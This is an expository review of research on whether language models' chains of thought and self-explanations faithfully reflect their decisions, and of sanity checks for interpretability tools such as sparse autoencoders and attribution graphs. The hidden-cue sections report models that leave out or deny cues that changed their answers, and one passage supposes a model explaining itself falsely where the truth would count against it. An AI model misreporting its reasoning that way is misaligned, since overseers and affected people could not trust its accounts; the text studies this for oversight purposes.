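Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The answer can depend on this reasoning because it becomes part of the model's input, but it doesn't have to, because the question is still in the input too. A chain of thought is not strictly a post-hoc explanation, since it comes before the answer, though people often read it as one.

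Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests of such explanations measure only self-consistency, which is agreement among a model's outputs, and not faithfulness, which is accuracy about its internal computation. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the answer and the explanation may come from parts of the network that share no parameters. The explanations can then agree with the decisions and still be false, as with the four loan applicants. This argument is convincing for claims about computation, but tests that change the input can still refute claims about behaviour.

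Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the tests' results differed widely. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of the explanations from the model LLaMA 2-7b passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored either 0% or 100%, because it tended to ignore whatever the experimenters changed, which some tests count as a pass and others as a failure.

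They also proposed a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which needs no changes to the wording of the input. It computes SHAP scores $\phi_j$ for the input tokens twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and rescales each set:

$$r_j=\frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

For a text of several tokens, it averages the rescaled scores over those tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists, so it is 1 if the answer and explanation rely on the input in the same proportions. Suppose the scores for income, postcode and age are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for a refusal and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the explanation. The similarity is $0.17/0.66$, or about 0.26, which would be a reason to distrust an explanation based on income.

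On three of the tasks, the models' average scores lay between −0.21 and 0.35. It is hard to say how bad these scores are, because nobody knows what a faithful explanation should score. Writing a clear sentence may require words that the model did not need to reach its decision. Parcalabescu and Frank class CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, though one that comes closer to the model's internal workings.

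Newer work still uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement between outputs. In one test from *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the experimenter edits a model's explanation so that it supports a different answer, then gives the edited text to the model in a new session with the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that always switches to the answer supported by the explanation it is given would pass every time, even if its original explanations were made up.

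### The hidden-cue test

A more informative test starts from something that the experimenter knows affected the answer. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the professor. The result is

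$$\frac{\text{switches to the cued answer in which the model acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all switches to the cued answer}}$$

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test chains of thought by adding cues to the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, the cues included a suggested answer and a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention them.

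In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that included it.

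Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs with a written cue. They acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these runs, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's number of parameters had little relation to how often it acknowledged the cue.

These percentages depend heavily on how the experimenter identifies acknowledgements. Young's main method was to ask another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning relied on the cue or merely mentioned it. The second method searched for telltale words and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

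| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other cue by the second method, but less often than most by the first. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% by the first method, almost double the 2025 figure. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could each have contributed to the difference. A single rate of "unfaithfulness" for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact cues and the judge's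 instructions.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a user, who normally reads only the final answer, is much less likely to learn about the cue than a developer who can read the reasoning.

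Training can change how openly a model reports a cue that influenced its answer. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method, gives examples in which two models abandon a correct answer for a wrong one in the question's metadata. The model trained with an older method doesn't mention the metadata, while the one trained with the new method works out the correct answer first and then notes that the metadata suggests another. It is unclear whether a model that learns to report planted cues would also report influences that nobody planted.

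### What a missing cue proves

If a cue changed the answer and the model did not mention it, the explanation is incomplete, but the reasons it did give may still be true. For example, a model might refuse an applicant because of both a low income and a manager's note in the file, and mention only the income.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have often mistaken incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. They ran the hidden-cue test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the affected chains unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same chains.

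One test replaces the chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on the chain, and the chain passes. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hidden-cue test passed this one, and for one combination of model and cue, 60% did. A failure is ambiguous, as Parcalabescu and Frank point out, because the model may not have needed written reasoning to answer the question. This ambiguity may be growing, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

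Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more chances. They sampled up to 128 chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains mentioned it. If $c$ of the $n$ chains that led to the cued answer mention the cue, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

One model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 chains for the professor's opinion, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Extra chains made little difference when the answer was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

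Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign that when a chain didn't mention the cue, it had often just left it out. But the formula produces a rise whenever any chain mentions the cue. If only 2 of 10 chains do, the probability of finding a mention is 0.2 with one chain and $1-56/252$, or about 0.78, with five. A model that disclosed the professor's opinion at random a fifth of the time would show the same pattern. The difference between cues is better evidence, since it suggests that models can readily report some influences and hardly ever report others, though neither finding helps an applicant who receives only one explanation.

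Their most interesting experiment separates two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. Let $x_h$ be the question with the cue, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote without the cue, and $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote with the cue. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the cued answer for a given question and reasoning. Then, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

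To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter removes the cue from the question but keeps the reasoning the model wrote when the cue was present. This reasoning changed the probability of the cued answer in every model and task of the main experiment with the professor's opinion, even though it didn't mention the professor. So the model had not simply picked an answer and attached unrelated text to it.

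An explanation can take part in a model's computation and still mislead people about the model's behaviour. Suppose a note in an applicant's file recommends refusal, and the model then writes a paragraph about irregular income that leads it to refuse. The refusal depends on the paragraph, but the model would have written a different paragraph without the note. An applicant who is told only about irregular income would not learn that the note made the difference.

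Parcalabescu and Frank object to the test because a model may also fail to mention a cue that it did not represent as a cue. The omission still misinforms the reader, but it is not evidence of concealment. A denial is more serious than an omission. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question even though they used one.

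Mentioning the cue doesn't prove that the model relied on it. The model could notice the professor's opinion, reject it in its reasoning, and reach the same answer for another reason. The test also covers only cues that the experimenter thought to plant.

### Explanations that help predict other answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hidden-cue tests check only for failures, which will become rarer as models become harder to sway. There were still plenty in Young's experiment, where the cues changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average, depending on the model. Their more basic objection is that a test for omissions cannot measure how much an explanation gets right.

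They call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, whether or not it describes the model's internal computation. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, the observer should be better able to predict its diagnosis for a similar but younger patient.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions with two possible answers. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The researchers paired each question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Using existing records avoided unrealistic combinations of features.

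For each pair, five other language models acted as observers. They saw the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, and predicted the model's second answer. They made one prediction without the model's explanation and one with it. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

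If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, NSG is $0.10/0.30$, or about 33%.

Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Among the datasets, NSG was highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. NSG falls short of 100% partly because models do not always give the same answer to the same question, but this inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the two models that Mayne and colleagues checked. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar comparison with human observers as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

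Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both cases, which fits a preference for saving the women, but swerving contradicts the stated principle.

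In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their race, sex or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the misleading explanations came from difficulty describing how the model used relevant information, not from an attempt to hide social bias.

### Prediction without dependence

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's decisions even if the model didn't use the stated reason. Suppose a model decides by postcode alone, approving everyone in postcode B and refusing everyone else, but its explanations attribute refusals to low income. Suppose also that, among similar applicants, an income rule and the postcode rule give the same decision 90% of the time. An observer who believes the explanation and applies the income rule will then be right 90% of the time. If the observer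 would have been right 70% of the time without the explanation, NSG is $0.20/0.30$, or about 67%. That is higher than the NSG of any model in the experiment.

Drawing the second question from real data makes this more likely, because features that occur together in the population will often occur together in the test. An unusual applicant, like the earlier query (40, A), would show that the explanation is false.

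A true explanation can also score zero, either because the observer could already predict the model's answers perfectly or because the stated reason concerns a detail that does not change in the second question. A high NSG is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's answer to depend on the stated reason.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

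| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage also appears in Gemma 3, which does not write out a separate chain of reasoning that it could draw on.

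The explanations in the right-hand column came from an outside model that saw only the question and the answer. It could not have observed the computation, yet its explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Different models may well decide such questions on similar grounds, so an outsider's explanation could still describe the behaviour correctly. But in that case most of the predictive value comes from a good guess about those grounds, and only the remaining tenth or so is evidence that a model can report something about itself.

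NSG is also an average, so an auditor cannot tell from a model's value of 35% whether a particular refusal letter belongs to the 5–15% that mislead. Mayne and colleagues warn that it gives no worst-case guarantee, and that they do not know how the results would carry over to a model with a reason to hide its motives. Such a model could explain itself accurately in ordinary cases but give false explanations in the few where the truth would count against it.

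### Rerunning a model on the evidence it cited

Another approach is to ask the model which parts of the input it relied on, then run it again on those parts alone. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*. The model labeled messages on a power system's control network as normal or critical. Each message became a short string of tokens for features such as its direction, command type, length and the time since the last message.

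GPT-4o first labelled the message. In a separate step, with different instructions, it received the message and the label and copied out the tokens it chose as evidence for the label. Kong and colleagues then ran the original labelling instructions on only the cited tokens, to test sufficiency, and on the rest of the message, to test comprehensiveness.

GPT-4o kept its decision in 95.64% of cases when given only the cited tokens, and changed it in 73.15% when they were removed. Removing them reversed 95.27% of critical decisions but only 44.19% of normal ones. This difference makes sense if the model answers "normal" when it finds no warning sign. A single suspicious command may explain a critical label, but no short list of tokens can capture the absence of anything suspicious.

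For critical messages, this is good evidence that the decision depended on the cited tokens. It is more direct than an observer's prediction, because the same model makes the decision each time. Comparing this result with the effect of deleting random tokens would show how much depends on which tokens are deleted.

The results do not show that GPT-4o found the evidence by looking back at its own reasoning. The labelling instructions described which kinds of message are dangerous, and GPT-4o cited the designated high-risk token whenever a message contained one. A simple program that copied every high-risk token would probably also have passed much of the test. The citations can be faithful to the model's behaviour without describing its computation.

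GPT-4o did much worse when it had to say what would have changed the decision. Kong and colleagues asked it for a one-token replacement that would reverse the label, then made the replacement and ran the model again. The label changed in 23.43% of cases. A refused loan applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision, and a model that can identify the right evidence may still give bad advice about what to change.

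## Features and circuits found inside language models

A language model's explanation of itself is another output, so researchers who have the weights often look for explanations in the model's activations instead. This field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to describe the computation faithfully in steps that a person can follow. But an activation can hold thousands of numbers, and making it readable takes another trained model or a large search. These tools can also give convincing results for a network that has learned nothing.

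### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single neuron in a language model rarely has one clear meaning, and its value may be high for several unrelated topics. Many researchers suspect that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. On this hypothesis, called superposition, each concept has its own direction (a pattern across many neurons), and only a few concepts are active at a time. Researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find these directions.

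Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. From an activation $x$, the SAE computes a list of feature values $z$, then uses $z$ to rebuild the activation as $\hat x$:

$$z=f(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets most of the values to zero. The list $z$ is much longer than $x$, often 32 times as long. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix $W^{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimizes

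$$\mathbb E_x\big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total size of the feature values. Suppose an activation is $(3,4)$ and the SAE has the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. It can rebuild the activation with values of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, at a penalty of $7\lambda$, or with a value of 5 on the third alone, at a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training favours the third direction, whether or not the language model uses it. Some newer SAEs drop the size penalty and limit the number of active features directly. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep only the $k$ largest feature values for each activation.

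Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training does not require the features to be readable. Features are labeled after training, usually by a second language model that reads the passages where a feature was most active and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A judge, also a language model, then uses the label to predict the feature's activity on other passages. In the "detection" version of this test, the judge tries to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether those are the words that activate the feature.

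A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active. The judge gets no information about how the feature affects the language model's output. The label might also describe something that often occurs alongside whatever activates the feature, and so could fail on different text.

### Random language models with similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the 2018 weight randomization test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each size. Some versions differ in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

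| Version | Weights and embeddings |
|---|---|
| Trained | The finished model |
| Step 0 | The model's original random weights, before any training |
| Re-randomized with embeddings | New random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized without embeddings | As above, but with the trained embeddings kept |
| Control | Trained weights, but every token gets a new random embedding each time it occurs |

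They trained SAEs on many layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B label the features and judge the labels.

In many settings, the trained and random versions had similar fuzzing scores, and SAEs often reconstructed their activations about equally well. For the largest model, the two versions' scores overlapped while the control was close to chance, which shows that the labelling procedure does not give high scores to everything. A random network still treats each token consistently, so the word "dog" produces related activations wherever it appears, and an SAE can find a "dog" feature. In the control, "dog" has no consistent embedding, so the SAE has no such feature to find.

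The label "dog" would be accurate in the random network, since the feature is active on that word. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might faithfully describe a simple computation that random networks perform, such as preserving the structure of their input. The score would still not be evidence that training had put the feature there.

They also found differences that the scores did not show. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random models, it stayed low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. But entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since the control had high entropy throughout and its features were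 nearly impossible to label.

Labelling scores separated trained from random networks better in small models. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia scored relatively low, and an earlier study of one-layer language models also found a clear gap between trained and random networks. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models of chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many meaningful concepts correspond to rare words, so the input already has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

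A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarizes replies from several interpretability researchers, who thought the results were valid but partly explained by the labelling procedure. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data as well as, or instead of, features of the model. Heap and colleagues have narrowed their claim. They first called the paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", but the revised title refers to the metrics, and they say that SAEs may still capture more from a trained model than from a random one.

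### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding together about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

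Explained variance measures how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. In a test with 3,200 equally common true features, three of four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, had directions close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with directions that don't match the true features.

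Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had random decoder directions that training could not change. In the second, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a random encoder, the part that determines when each feature is active. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

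| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is how accurately a single feature classifies text, for example by sentiment, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The best handicapped sparse autoencoder scored 0.87 on label quality, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

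The paper's headline comparison uses the best handicapped SAE for each measure (0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing). No single handicapped SAE came close to the fully trained SAEs on every measure. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training usually helps, but often by so little that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs".

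The handicapped SAEs are also less random than they sound. A direction $d$ with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $r$ that training is free to choose. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any of these restricted directions being able to match a given true feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$. But $u$ could point almost straight at the feature, which would give $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the "close to random" decoder could still have learned a great deal.

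Another reason a random decoder is a weak test of labels is that labels describe when a feature is active, which a trained encoder can still learn. The random encoder is the more relevant comparison. Only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

A less prominent result, on Llama 3 8B, supports the paper's case better. A handicapped SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An editing score of around 0.5 on that model is therefore almost no evidence about whether the SAE found real features.

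Korznikov and colleagues also argue that TopK's success on the artificial data does not carry over, because handicapped TopK SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones on real activations. That doesn't quite follow, because if the measures cannot distinguish good features from bad ones, the trained TopK SAE may have found the model's real features and still received a similar score.

Another check is to train several SAEs from different random starting points and compare their features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between trained SAEs with the similarity between random sets of directions. With limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between SAEs was still within 1.5% of the random level. Labelling the features of two such SAEs might produce very different lists.

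### Replacing Texas with California

Labelling scores concern when a feature is active, while interventions test what the feature does by changing it and observing the model's output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used interventions to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have computed this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or used a direct link between Dallas and Austin learned in training.

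The researchers built a replacement model by training a transcoder, whose 30 million features took the place of the original model's neurons. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE rebuilds the same activation it reads. The replacement model copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and included error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The researchers then traced which features contributed to which others and drew the result as an attribution graph. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", along with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

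The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and added "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

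Testing a graph by intervening on the original model is partly independent of the explanation, as Šekrst and Geld note. The features belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the original model, and a wrong graph would tend to predict changes that do not happen. Direct effects before a certain layer are weaker evidence, because the intervention holds activations at chosen values up to that layer and these effects therefore agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's final output the most important evidence.

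The strength of the intervention also matters. Let $T$, $C$ and $D$ be the strengths of the Texas, California and Dallas features, and suppose the model chooses the answer with the higher score:

$$\text{Austin}=2T+D,\qquad \text{Sacramento}=2C$$

At first $T=D=1$ and $C=0$, so Austin outscores Sacramento 3 to 0. Swapping Texas for California at equal strength ($T=0$, $C=1$) gives Austin 1 and Sacramento 2. If the shortcut is stronger, so that Austin scores $T+2D$ and Sacramento scores $C$, the same swap gives Austin 2 and Sacramento 1, and the answer doesn't change. Setting $C$ to 3 would still produce "Sacramento", even though most of Austin's original score came from the shortcut. A successful swap therefore shows that the two-step route exists and can determine the answer. Judging how much that route contributed to the original answer also requires knowing how strongly the researcher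 had to activate California.

In some of the other swaps, Lindsey and colleagues had to intervene more strongly, mostly when the new features did not represent a US state. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. Each graph also takes considerable human effort. This is one motivation for natural language autoencoders, which turn activations directly into text.

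### A substitute that works differently

A replacement model can give the right outputs by the wrong steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that computes absolute values. For each number in its input, the network uses two neurons:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned these same steps. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$:

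$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

For instance, with $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the ReLU gives $3-2=1$ when $x=p$, so the output is exactly right. The original network treats $p$ like any other input and needs three active neurons. The transcoder's training favours having fewer features active, and it needs only one for $p$ because, unlike the original network, it has memorized that input.

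An explanation based on this transcoder would be false. It would attribute the first output to the first three inputs, because raising any of them raises $p\cdot x$, but in the original network the first output depends only on the first input. Someone could find the error by changing the second input and running the original network.

Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian (how fast each output changes with each input) as well as its outputs. In the toy example, this removed the memorized feature. It might work less well in a language model, where superposition could blur the Jacobian, and the transcoder might also learn to match the Jacobian in unhelpful ways. Olah describes the note as very preliminary. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it affects graphs like the one for Dallas.

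### Thousands of circuits for one function

Even without a replacement model, many explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests, as Méloux and colleagues found with their small logical networks. One of these had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is, and accept either case.

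A search for circuits that still compute XOR without the rest of the network found 85 that made no mistakes. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. A second search started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network whose values behaved like the algorithm's steps under intervention. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

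As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not affect large language models in the same way. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

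Whether having several explanations matters depends on how they are used. For an engineer who only needs to predict or change a behaviour, any explanation that allows this may be enough. That isn't enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses the applicant's postcode, because one acceptable circuit might include a step that uses it and another might not.

### Mappings that can fit random networks

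Some researchers start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much freedom this search can have before it stops being informative. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second person named is the giver.

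The researchers look for that variable in the model's activations with an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rearranges an activation $h$ into new coordinates. They run the model on two sentences, replace the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable in one run with those from the other, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back into an ordinary activation. If the copied value means that the first person is the giver, the algorithm now predicts "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

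Researchers normally restrict $\phi$ to linear functions, and so assume that the model stores each variable as a direction or a set of directions. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. They assume that there are countably many possible inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

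The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. If a layer retains all the information in the sentence, $\phi$ can compute who the giver is, even if the model never does. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return an activation that makes the remaining layers output the required name. The intervention then changes the model's answer even though the variable exists only in the map.

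Flexible maps also succeeded in practice, even with networks that could not do the task. Using a small reversible neural network as $\phi$, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized Pythia models of every size they tried. Linear maps came close to 100% on the 410-million-parameter model only once it was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. The linear restriction therefore made the test informative here. But there is good evidence that some networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear search could miss. There is no accepted rule for how flexible the map should be.

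The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and such a map might fit particular inputs so closely that it fails on new ones. This objection is weaker against the experiments, because Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on swaps they had not used to train the map.

The Dallas experiment is less exposed to this problem than a search with a flexible map. Its features are linear directions that were trained to predict the layers' outputs, not to make a later swap produce "Sacramento". Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, trained their maps to make the swaps succeed. Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped the Dallas features before measuring the effects of changing them.

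### Testing explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of a network, like findings from brain scans, are estimates from limited data, and should come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with networks that contain no relevant mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance.

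For the comparison, a researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomized networks and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score of the explanation for the real network and $T^{(b)}$ the score for random network $b$. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, $\hat p$ is $4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to bring $\hat p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches the real one.

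The paper applies this to probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions.

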